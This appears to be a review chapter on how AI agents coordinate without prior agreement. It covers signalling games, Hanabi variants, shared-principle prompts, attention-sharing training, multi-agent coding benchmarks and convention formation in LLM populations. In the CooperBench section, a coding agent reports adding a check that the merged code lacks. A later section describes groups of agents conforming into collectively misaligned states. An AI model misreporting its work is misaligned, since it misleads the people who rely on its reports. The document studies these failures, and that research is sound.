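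Two players can fail to coordinate because they follow the same rule. In Permuted Levers, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that if both players switch to the lever their partner just pulled, they will keep missing each other, so one must follow and the other stay. Its program starts with lever 1, follows if the partner's lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays. But the players number the levers differently, and each starts at its own lever 1. Unless these are the same lever, each sees the partner on a higher-numbered lever and follows, so they swap. Each then sees the partner on lever 1, so both stay put, on different levers, for the rest of the game.

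With five levers, the players start on the same one a fifth of the time, which by this report's own calculation gives an expected score of 2 out of 10 and a failure rate of 80 per cent. In self-play, Opus's programs scored 2.27 and failed 79 per cent of the time. Opus's program does well when paired with DeepSeek's, which always copies the partner after a miss. DeepSeek's program moves again while Opus's stays, so they meet in the third round.

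Even a human convention that a model knows can cause failure. Hayler and colleagues had text agents play a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Many human players follow the "Good Touch Principle", which says not to hint at cards that will never be played. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro told GPT-5.2 which of its cards were 1s, to point out a newly drawn red 1. The hint also covered a yellow 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner wouldn't hint at a useless card, so it played the older of the two, the yellow 1, and lost the game with a score of zero.

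### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Hayler and colleagues also measured what text agents do in Cat and Dog when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. They stopped the game at a fixed point, prompted the model 100 times and counted its choices. With the standard description, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75 per cent of the time. When they added to the prompt that the model's partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5 per cent.

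Only the description of the partner changed, so GPT-5.2 took its partner into account and wasn't just following a fixed habit. It had some reason to signal, because if a copy reasons the same way, Bob should pick whatever code Alice picks. However, Hayler and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply in this version. The copies receive different prompts, one as Alice and the other as Bob, and what a model does as Alice often doesn't fit how it reads the light as Bob. Most leading models also give varying answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to prevent this.

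In terms of team reasoning, being told about the copy assures each player that the other reasons as she does. But team reasoning also requires one combination to be better than all the others, and "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good. Two identical reasoners with no reason to prefer either code can still choose different ones. A model that could check how it would read the light as Bob before signalling as Alice would have better grounds for confidence that the two codes match.

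The other two changes did not involve the partner. One replaced the signal, a light that is on or off, with a choice between red and blue. In the other, Hayler and colleagues translated the whole description into German. Both changed how often the models chose each action, although neither affected the payoffs or what the players could see. Bacharach's theory allows for this, since new words bring different attributes to mind. But the safe option is equally safe in every language, and an agent that had worked out why would have chosen it each time.

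### The best-paid lever and the red arrow

In Cat and Dog, two codes have equal payoffs, and the models go wrong by using words to break the tie. Hayler and colleagues designed the Semantic Selection Game to test what happens when the payoffs leave no tie. Two players each choose a lever and must match. One lever pays 1.01, more than any other, and a "big red arrow" marks a different lever.

The players succeed if they both choose the same lever, whichever it is. Team reasoning selects the better-paid one, since matching there is best for the pair. But the extra hundredth is very little compared with what they lose by failing to match. If the lever marked with the arrow pays 1 and the other pays 1.01, a player does better choosing the arrow when she thinks her partner is more than about 50.2 per cent likely to choose it (original calculation). Like Charness and Sontuoso's participants, who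 could choose the odd colour or the odd shape, the players must first agree on which frame to use, in this case payoffs or markings.

Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Most of the other models switched between the arrow and the best-paid option, and cross-play scores were low. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the best-paid option across the games. Still, two agents like Opus would lose only a hundredth of a point by both following the arrow. The models that switched would lose more, because they would sometimes fail to match even their own copies.

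A second task, the Semantic Convention Game, sets alphabetical order against payoffs. Only Alice knows which of four numbered columns is active. She picks one of four rows, A to D, and Bob sees her choice and picks a column. They earn nothing unless he picks the active column, and even then only two of the rows have a payoff.

| Active column | Row that pays 1 | Row that pays 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
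| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | C | A |
| 4 | D | C |

Pairing A with 1, B with 2 and so on always earns 1. Pairing each column with its best row, so that A means 3 and B means 1, always earns 1.01. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, they earn nothing, whichever column is active. Opus's programs used the alphabetical code in three of its six runs, so its programs from two different runs could easily be incompatible.

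Tiny Hanabi has the same conflict with larger differences in payoff. Each player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees the first player's choice. If both choose B, they always get 8. They can get 10 every time, but only if the first player chooses A with card 2 and C with card 1, the reverse of the obvious order. GPT-5.2 worked this out from the payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred A for card 1 and B for card 2, a convention it called "natural, memorable" that yields 9 on average. Code agents from different models averaged 6.48, less than the 8 they would have got by always choosing B.

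### Where wording helps

Tiny Hanabi Fixed changes the payoffs so that A can stand for either card. This gives the game much the same structure as Cat and Dog, with two equally good conventions and a safe option. Signalling earns 10 if the partner reads the signal correctly and nothing otherwise, while the safe option earns 8, so signalling is worthwhile only if the partner reads it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. The code agents from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them paired A with 1 and C with 2. Other-play and off-belief learning can't use the order of the letters, so agents trained with them would take the safe option.

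This game differs from Cat and Dog in its labels. Letters and numbers each have one standard order, and matching the two orders gives one code. "Cat" and "dog" have an alphabetical order, but "on" and "off" have several conflicting orders. Wording helps when every partner is likely to see the same relation in it, so a model that has found one relation still has to check for others. Text agents did worse with the same letters and numbers. In self-play they averaged 7.80 and 7.88, slightly less than the safe option, and failed about one time in five.

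Hint-Guess, a game from *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022), is the better case for text agents. A hinter and a guesser lay out five cards each, and every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one card from her own hand. The guesser then tries to pick the target.

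If the target is 1B and the hinter also has a 1B, she will obviously show it. Some hints take more thought. Suppose the hinter has 1B and 3C, the guesser has 1B and 2A, and the hinter shows 3C. That card has nothing in common with either of the guesser's cards, but the hinter would have shown 1B to mean 1B, so 3C must mean 2A. Ten university students, paired with one another, found the target 75 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for random guessing.

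Reinforcement-learning agents found this much harder. Ma and colleagues report that agents with a standard neural network scored 0.85 with their training partners and 0.27 with strangers. Other-play reached only 0.35 with strangers. Off-belief learning reached about 0.28, because the game depends on hints that carry no penalty, and off-belief learning teaches agents not to interpret such hints. A network that took the features of each possible action as input did better, but its agents split into two groups. One group paired cards that were alike and the other paired cards that were different. Agents scored over 0.7 with members of their own group and close to zero with members of the other.

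A shared way of describing the cards was not enough, because a hint could point to either a similar card or a dissimilar one. Language models have an advantage here, since people overwhelmingly use a similar thing to point at a similar thing, and the models' training text reflects that. Hayler and colleagues paired text agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In three of four kinds of test hand, including the kind that takes the extra step of reasoning, all the models gave the hint a person would give and their partners always guessed correctly. In the fourth and hardest kind, 92 per cent of guesses were correct. Each hinter played 12 games with each kind of hand, so small differences between models mean little, but overall accuracy was far above chance.

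The remaining failures came from overly clever conventions. In one game the hinter showed 1B for the target 1B, but GPT-5.4 guessed 1A because it had devised a more efficient convention in which 1B meant 1A. Code agents routinely devised such conventions by sorting both hands and matching the cards by position, and none of their programs used the reasoning about 3C. Writing a program that has to handle every possible hand seems to encourage a general convention, whereas a text agent looks at ten particular cards.

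Reading the rules can also help agents where ordinary trial and error gets stuck. In the trampoline-tiger game, Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger, and only Alice knows which. Bob sees whether she jumps and then decides whether to pull it. Alice would jump only if it was a trampoline, so Bob can infer from her jump that he should pull. Agents trained with common reinforcement-learning methods usually learn never to jump or pull, since neither player gains by changing alone. Several language models worked out the better solution from the description. Any partner who understands the payoffs would interpret the jump the same way, which isn't true of the light in Cat and Dog.

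### More capable models and longer reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models and longer reasoning reduce these failures, as they should if the failures came from not thinking hard enough. When Hayler and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 mini from low to high, its average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 to 0.86. Longer reasoning made the small models more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that the partner would follow it. Hayler and colleagues report the same decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort each have a standard error of about 1, so they show no clear trend.

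Some models do even worse with no reasoning at all. OLMo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-14B, two open-weight models, chose well in Cat and Dog when they could reason and much worse when they had to answer immediately.

Three newer models became more cautious with more effort. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model, playing Alice, revealed the animal.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
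|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 at high effort revealed the animal about as often as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, generally a stronger model than GPT-5.2, almost always took the risk. Hayler and colleagues measured only Alice's choice for these models, so the table shows how often they relied on a code, not how often the code worked. Qwen3-Max-Thinking also did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B.

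In a small cross-model test, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, two of them from the newer generation, each played Alice with all four as Bob, for five games per pairing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 with every Bob, as an Alice who always reveals would. The other three Alices averaged 2.75, though five games per pairing is too few to rank them.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight widely used models in a setting where the instructions asked them to help their teammates and helping had no downside for them. General ability did not predict success there either. The setting lacked the strategic difficulty that Cat and Dog isolates, so the models failed for a different reason, but neither result suggests that agents will learn to work together simply by becoming more capable.

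Hayler and colleagues name three likely causes of the failures: the models misunderstand the coordination problem, don't notice that no convention exists yet, and reason poorly about how a partner will interpret them. Their experiments don't separate these causes. Much of the evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which Hayler and colleagues consider faithful because it closely matched the hidden reasoning of the open-weight models. But a model's written and hidden reasoning can match even if neither caused its action.

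They ran the full set of tasks only on GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and, for code agents, three other models of the same generation. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were among the strongest models by December 2026. The differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 make it hard to guess how those four models would behave.

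## Ways to establish a shared frame

Language models misread each other in Cat and Dog because each treats its own code for the light as the natural one. Their developers could agree beforehand on how agents should handle such codes. Agents could also establish a shared frame after they meet, by watching each other, talking, or playing together many times. These methods differ in how much the two sides must already share.

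### Agreeing on principles before the meeting

Hayler and colleagues extend the idea of a shared training method to language models with a coordination-friendly definition (CFD), a short text of general coordination principles that separate developers could all give their agents. They compare it to the written "constitutions" that hold models to common safety standards. In most of their tests they put the text in the prompt, which any developer can do regardless of the other software around the model.

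Under the first version, which was written by hand, an agent should avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To spot one, the agent asks whether a different, equivalent signalling code could replace the current one, and whether players in the same position could swap roles. Since most actions rely on some convention, the agent must also judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential. In Cat and Dog, "on means cat" fails the test because "on means dog" would work equally well, while showing Bob the animal needs no code. The test uses words to do much of what other-play does by shuffling labels.

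The table shows how text agents did in self-play, first without the definition and then with it.

| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | GPT-5.2, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, average reward | GPT-5.2, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 77.0 → 49.9 |
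| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% | −149.7 → −15.9 | −13.0 → −13.7 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.84 |

Failure rates in the other two tasks, Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers, did not change. The definition therefore lowered the failure rate in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

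Those counts make the definition look more effective than it was in the two Ad-Hoc Conventions tasks. A game there counts as a failure only if the pair earns 49.5 or less, and a pair that takes the safe option in all ten rounds earns 50. With the definition, agents repeatedly took the safe option, so they almost never failed but earned much less than before. They could have done better by learning a code in the first round, as Gemini 3 Pro's programs did. But such a code still has an equally good mirror image in round two, so an agent that applies the test literally will keep rejecting it.

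The definition has a similar drawback in Brittle Bridge. One player has to cross while the other keeps stepping back. Nothing distinguishes the players, so any choice of who goes first is a role assignment they could flip. With the definition, some pairs deadlocked, each waiting for the other to step onto the bridge. Grok's failure rate doubled, but its average reward improved greatly because a collapse loses 1,000 points and a deadlock loses one point per turn. A single collapse in the 50 games would have lowered the average by 20, so there can't have been any with the definition.

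Hayler and colleagues call this problem under-coordination and prefer it to the opposite error of relying on a convention the partner may not have. Off-belief learning has the same problem.

The definition worked best between different models in Cat and Dog. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 each played Alice with all four as Bob, and every game in all 16 pairings ended with the safe 5 points. Hayler and colleagues also tried replacing the definition with worked examples of good play from three other games. Some pairings still lost points on average, so the models did not reliably extract the principle from the examples. The definition also kept longer reasoning from lowering scores. At high effort, GPT-5 mini scored 0.86 without the definition and 4.92 with it.

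Code agents gained much less from the definition. In Cat and Dog, the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. The definition also led code agents to consistently choose the highest-paying lever in the Semantic Selection Game, although it does not specify whether payoffs or markings matter more. Elsewhere the agents adjusted their programs to the definition but rarely covered unusual cases. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score of 8. Because the definition rules out arbitrary conventions, it gave the agents a reason to drop the alphabetical code that nearly all of their programs had shared.

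### Searching for a better definition

Hayler and colleagues did not refine the text by hand. They had language models search for a better one, a process known as meta-learning, using Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge as the training games:

1. The search starts from five candidate definitions.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes programs for the games without seeing any definition. The search reuses these programs, so differences in score come from the definitions and not from luck in the writing.
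3. The search picks a definition that no other candidate beats across the two games.
4. GPT-5.4 proposes several changes to it, such as adding, removing or rewording one point, and the search takes one of the proposals at random. Occasionally it starts a new definition from scratch.
5. A critic revises the programs to comply with the new definition, and the programs then play with programs from other runs. A cheap test on one game comes first, and a full test on both games follows.
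6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for 20 rounds.

Asking for varied proposals mattered most. When Hayler and colleagues gave the search information about which games had gone wrong, it tended to produce definitions that fitted only those games.

The resulting text is about a third as long as the hand-written one. It favours actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations the partner might plausibly make, and discourages actions that work only if the partner guesses a particular unstated reason. It no longer includes the question of whether a code has an equivalent.

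The search trained only on code agents, because using text agents would have cost about a hundred times more. Even so, the new definition gave Grok 4.1 Fast a higher overall score as a text agent than the hand-written one did. It also brought modest gains when code agents built on different models were paired, but none when other models' programs were paired with programs from the same model. Neither definition helped text agents in the three-colour version of Hanabi. The search used only two training games, so it may have missed principles that other tasks need.

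If two developers adopt different definitions, they face the original problem again, now in choosing a definition. This is the same regress that arises in choosing frames, but it is easier to stop here because the developers can talk to each other and need to agree only once.

### Looking at the same thing

A definition can rule out some options, but it can't single out one of several identical ones, and neither can other-play. Suppose two strangers must choose the same card out of five, and each sees the cards in a different order and in different colours. An agent trained with other-play won't choose a card for being green or for being on the left, so it has no basis for choosing. People in this position would look at the card they wanted and watch where the other person looked, which psychologists call joint attention.

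*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATE, a method that gives agents a version of this ability. It applies to neural networks that compute an attention map, a record of how much weight the network gives each part of an image. MATE adds the partner's map from the previous step to what each agent sees. Other-play shows each agent a differently shuffled picture, so a program first converts the map to the receiver's layout.

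Seeing the map isn't enough, because agents could attach private meanings to looking at a corner of the screen. MATE therefore trains them to look at objects that matter to the task, and to look where the partner is looking or soon will. During training, a detector marks the relevant objects. Let p_i(e) be the share of agent i's attention that falls on object e, and let q_j(e) be a target based on the partner, agent j. If the partner next focuses on e after δ steps, e gets the weight η^δ, where η is between 0 and 1, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. With η at 0.9, a card the partner looks at now has a weight of 1 before scaling, and a card it will look at in two steps has 0.81. The training penalty is

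L_MATE = − average over both agents and all time steps of [ sum over objects e of q_j(e) × log p_i(e) ].

The penalty, L_MATE, is smallest when the agent's attention has the same distribution over the objects as the target. Training minimises L_RL + λ × L_MATE, where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning objective and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE on three games. In the card game, agents have seven steps to look around before each privately picks a card. In a foraging game, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and both must be at an apple to load it. In the third, a layout of Overcooked V2, only one cook can see the recipe.

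| Game | Self-play agents, own partner | Self-play agents, cross-play | Other-play, cross-play | High entropy, cross-play | MATE, own partner | MATE, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (chance is 0.20) | perfect | chance | chance | chance | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Foraging | 0.36 | 0.23 | below 0.45 | below 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Overcooked V2 | 167.6 | 104.2 | 116.8 | 125.3 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

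The card game favours MATE by design, since other-play agents get no information about their partner and can't beat chance. Benintendi and colleagues' tests of removing one part of the method at a time are more informative. Agents that saw each other's attention but had no penalty tying it to objects stayed at chance. Agents trained with the penalty but without other-play matched perfectly with the partners they trained with, but only at chance with others. The same was true of agents trained with an earlier method that rewards partners for aligning their attention. So a channel between agents helps strangers coordinate only if training also prevents private codes from forming in it.

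MATE's lead in Overcooked V2 is less certain, because it is only 7 and the high-entropy score has a standard error of 14.4. The cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much shared attention could help.

MATE requires both agents to have networks that produce an attention map, and each agent needs access to the other's map. Two robots could not get these maps just by looking at each other unless their makers had agreed on a format. The agents in these tests were trained separately but with the same network design and training method, and none of them played with people.

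### Talking it through

Language-model agents can tell each other what they plan to do. *CooperBench*, by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), tests whether this produces a common understanding. In each of its 652 tasks, two coding agents must each add a different feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but in 77 per cent of the tasks the reference solutions edit overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's feature, but they can send messages at any time. At the end, a program merges their work and runs the tests for both features.

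Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. For four of the five models, messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts, in which both agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. But it did not significantly raise any model's success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents could agree on where each would work, but had more difficulty agreeing on what the code should do. Agents that agreed early and precisely on where to work had fewer conflicts. The conflict rate was 29.4 per cent when an agent sent a plan on its first turn and 51.5 per cent otherwise, and the difference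 held at seven of eight levels of difficulty. In one case, two agents divided up the line numbers but never discussed the values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

In the language of frames, the agents had come to see the task in the same way as far as territory was concerned, and not as far as design was. Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find out why:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
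|---|---|
| An agent heard its partner's plan and acted as if the partner's work would not exist | 42% |
| An agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something its partner could not check | 32% |
| An agent left out information or did not answer a question | 26% |

The first cause most weakens the idea that talk creates common ground, because the agent received the information but did not use it. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, which makes sense with users who may be trying to mislead them. But when a partner works on a separate copy, the agent can't verify any of its claims.

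The second cause matters for Sugden's theory, in which public promises can assure a team reasoner that others will do their parts. A coding agent's promise gives little assurance if agents often break their promises. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Successful pairs made promises that left little to interpret, such as by naming exact line ranges or offering the partner two complete plans to choose between.

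These results are from January 2026, and better ways of organising the agents have since closed the gap. *Relic* (September 2026), named after a system for organising teams of agents, compares three arrangements on 47 pairs of features, all using Claude Opus 4.6. One agent working alone completed 26 pairs, two agents under the benchmark's standard arrangement completed 13, and two agents under Relic completed 28. On the whole benchmark, excluding its broken tasks, Relic reached 79 per cent, while the best published results were 59 per cent for pairs of equals and 74 per cent for teams with a leader.

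Letting agents see each other's code does not solve the problem by itself. According to a May report by CooperBench (2026), agents that shared their work through Git, a standard tool for combining code, sometimes adopted each other's versions until both had the same solution and one feature was lost. Claude Opus 4.5's programs followed each other in a similar way in Permuted Levers. Putting one agent in charge resolved most conflicts, but the whole team failed when that agent combined the work badly.

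### Agreement through repeated contact

Agents that meet often enough may not need to discuss conventions, since they can learn them from the results of their interactions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), using populations of 24 agents built on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five interactions. Nobody told them they belonged to a population, and each saw the letters in a new random order every time.

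With all four models, every agent eventually chose the same letter. Three of the models got there by about round 15, and Llama 2 70B took longer. Agents also converged in groups of 200 and when choosing from all 26 letters. They mostly kept their letter after a match and switched after a miss. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match in its first interaction, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a miss.

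Populations nevertheless favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. The bias came from how agents responded to their memories. Suppose one agent played Q against M and then M against Q, failing to match both times, while another had the same history with the letters swapped. An unbiased agent would choose Q in the first case as often as M in the second. Llama 3.1 chose Q 45 per cent of the time in the first case and M 85 per cent of the time in the second. Its policy was therefore not equivariant, and repeated play turned this asymmetry into a convention for the whole population.

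A few agents that never change their choice can overturn such a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the population for Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent for Llama 2 70B, and it also depended on which letter the population had settled on.

### The pull of the majority

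De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave their agents no reward. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title, each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions. A randomly chosen agent sees everyone else's current opinion and picks its own again. This repeats until each agent has had about ten turns.

Let m be the average opinion, counting one option as +1 and the other as −1, so a group split 30 to 20 has m = 0.2. For nearly every model they tested, the probability of choosing the first option came close to

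P(m) = ½ [ tanh(βm) + 1 ].

De Marzo and colleagues use a number β, the majority force, to measure how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. In the group split 30–20, an agent with β = 1 joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, which is no more than the majority's present share, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 2 it joins 69 per cent of the time, and the majority tends to grow. The formula also describes magnets, in which atoms line up with their neighbours only below a certain temperature.

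Complete agreement requires a stronger pull toward the majority, meaning a larger β. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues use. At β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average and a group of 500 has about nine. For most models, β shrinks as the group grows, so the largest group that can reliably agree is the one at which β has fallen to the threshold.

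| Model | Largest group that can reliably agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no limit found up to 1,000 |

Models that scored better on a general knowledge test had larger limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limits to perception, arguing that models always follow a three-to-one majority at any group size and that only narrow majorities become harder to read in a long list. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference when models counted items in lists of different lengths, so it isn't clear that perception explains everything.

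Both *Science Advances* studies used models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models vary widely when they have to start coordinating on their own. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (November 2026) gave pairs of agents a shared memory store without prompting them to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store, because an agent that never writes gives its partner nothing to follow, even if both are good at following majorities. They also differed partly in whether they looked again after their partner had written.

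### Agreeing on the wrong thing

A group can agree on something its members would not have chosen individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play the matching game with pairs of words that are sensitive to bias. Agents built on Llama 3.1 individually preferred one word of a pair, but groups of six or more settled on the other. Chance mattered less in larger groups, and past a certain size every population of a given model that reached agreement chose the same word. Developers can therefore predict the outcome for large groups, but not by questioning a single agent.

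The experiments show that agreement can form without anyone weighing the options. They don't show groups settling on a less rewarding option, because all the options in these games gave the same reward. But an agent that responds only to how many others hold an opinion would join a majority for Lo as readily as one for Hi. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in later work, groups of individually aligned agents settled into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". Reversing the conditions that caused the shift did not simply undo it.

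Conventions formed this way also hold only within the group that formed them. Given the words "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi-4 agents converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations converged on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. Each population is then perfectly coordinated, but a Qwen agent that meets a GPT-4o agent will choose a different word. None of these studies mixed models within a population, so they did not test how long two such groups would take to merge their conventions.

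### What the agents must already share

| Method | What both sides need before it can work | Partners it has worked with |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination-friendly definition | The same short text in both prompts | Different companies' models, most clearly in Cat and Dog |
| MATE | The same training method and access to each other's attention maps | Agents of the same design from other training runs |
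| Conversation | A common language and a channel | Copies of one model, for dividing up work |
| Repeated contact | The same set of options, visible results and enough rounds | Copies of one model |

The definition needs the least technical preparation of the four methods and is the only one with good evidence across companies. It is also the only one that needs no channel or second meeting, so it suits two cars that will pass each other once. Its weakness is that it does not distinguish a code the partners worked out together in the last five minutes from one that a single partner made up. Whether a convention is arbitrary depends on the partner. If Alice has already used "on means cat" successfully with Bob, it is common knowledge between them, but with a stranger it is a guess. A better definition would have agents consider what their particular partner has seen.

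## Where learned policies depart from the theories' assumptions

Theories of frames and team reasoning assume that a player who considers what her partner has seen will form a judgement and act on it. They also assume that she treats the same problem the same way each time, has some idea how likely her partner is to share her frame, can come to see the two of them as "we", and is right to treat that "we" as an agent. Recent experiments on trained agents bear on all of these assumptions, although few of the experimenters had the theories in mind.

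### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes only the units, so the best replies and the combination of choices that is best for the group stay the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether language models treat such games alike. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation. In each round, each copy received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator received a penalty of 10 and the defector received none.

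Han and colleagues scaled these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also wrote the prompts in five languages and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. The experiment had 10,000 games and 200,000 choices in total. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
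| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The highest of ten cooperation rates will exceed the lowest by chance alone, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to measure the gap chance produces. For every model, more than 99 per cent of the shuffled gaps were smaller than the real one. But the models responded differently to scale. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as penalties grew. Averaged over all five models, the gap is only 15 points.

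Most of the change came at or below the original scale, where the penalties become fractions. A company could write the same penalty as 6 cents or as 0.06 dollars, and these results suggest that the choice could affect whether its agent cooperates. Both players in a game always saw the same units, so the study doesn't show what happens when two companies use different ones.

The units also changed how the personas affected cooperation. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. With Qwen the difference was 91 points. Han and colleagues don't know why. One guess is that in a story about an interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect is one who cooperates with the police.

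Team reasoning predicts that rescaling the payoffs will not change cooperation in this game. If the group's payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs, a lone cooperator leaves the pair with an average penalty of 5, compared with 6 for mutual defection. A player in the we-frame should therefore cooperate at every scale, even if she is sure that her partner will defect. (This calculation is original and treats each round as a separate game.) In Bacharach's model, the rate of cooperation would then equal ω, the probability that a player thinks as "we". To match Grok's behavior, ω would have to more than triple when the payoffs are rescaled. Bacharach thought that certain features of the payoffs could prompt the we-frame, but rescaling changes none of them.

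One could repair the theory by treating the way a number is written as part of the frame, so that "0.06" and "6" bring different concepts to mind. Fractions are rarer in text and language models tokenize them differently, which Han and colleagues list as one possible cause. Another possible cause is that the story and the persona stay the same while the penalties shrink, so the story and persona have more influence on the choice. But a theory that adds a new frame for every unexpected choice can fit any result, which was Janssen's worry about inferring availability from behaviour.

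### The same game in a different story

A change of story is a weaker test, because anyone who believes in frames expects it to matter. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a score for how much it matters. Let p and q be a model's choice frequencies under two stories with the same payoffs, and let m be their average. The distance between them is

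D = ½ × (divergence of p from m) + ½ × (divergence of q from m),

where the divergence of p from m is the sum over all actions a of p(a) × ln[p(a)/m(a)]. D is 0 if the frequencies are identical and ln 2 if they don't overlap. The robustness score is R = 1 − D/ln 2, so 1 means that the story made no difference.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues applied the score to an experiment that Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari published in 2024. Three language models each played four games 300 times under each of two framings: a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. The table covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, with scores calculated from the published rates.

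| Model | Cooperated in the business story | Cooperated in the friends story | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% | 0.32 |

The friends story raised cooperation by about 44 points on average across the four games. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had read the rates off charts, so they shrank every effect by 30 per cent as a precaution and still found a rise of 31 points. The 30 per cent is arbitrary, but the effect is too large for chart-reading errors to explain. These models are several generations old, though Cobben and colleagues saw similar swings in newer ones.

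GPT-3.5 scored best because it mostly defected in both stories. A model that ignored the payoffs completely could score 1, so a high score is not a sign of skill.

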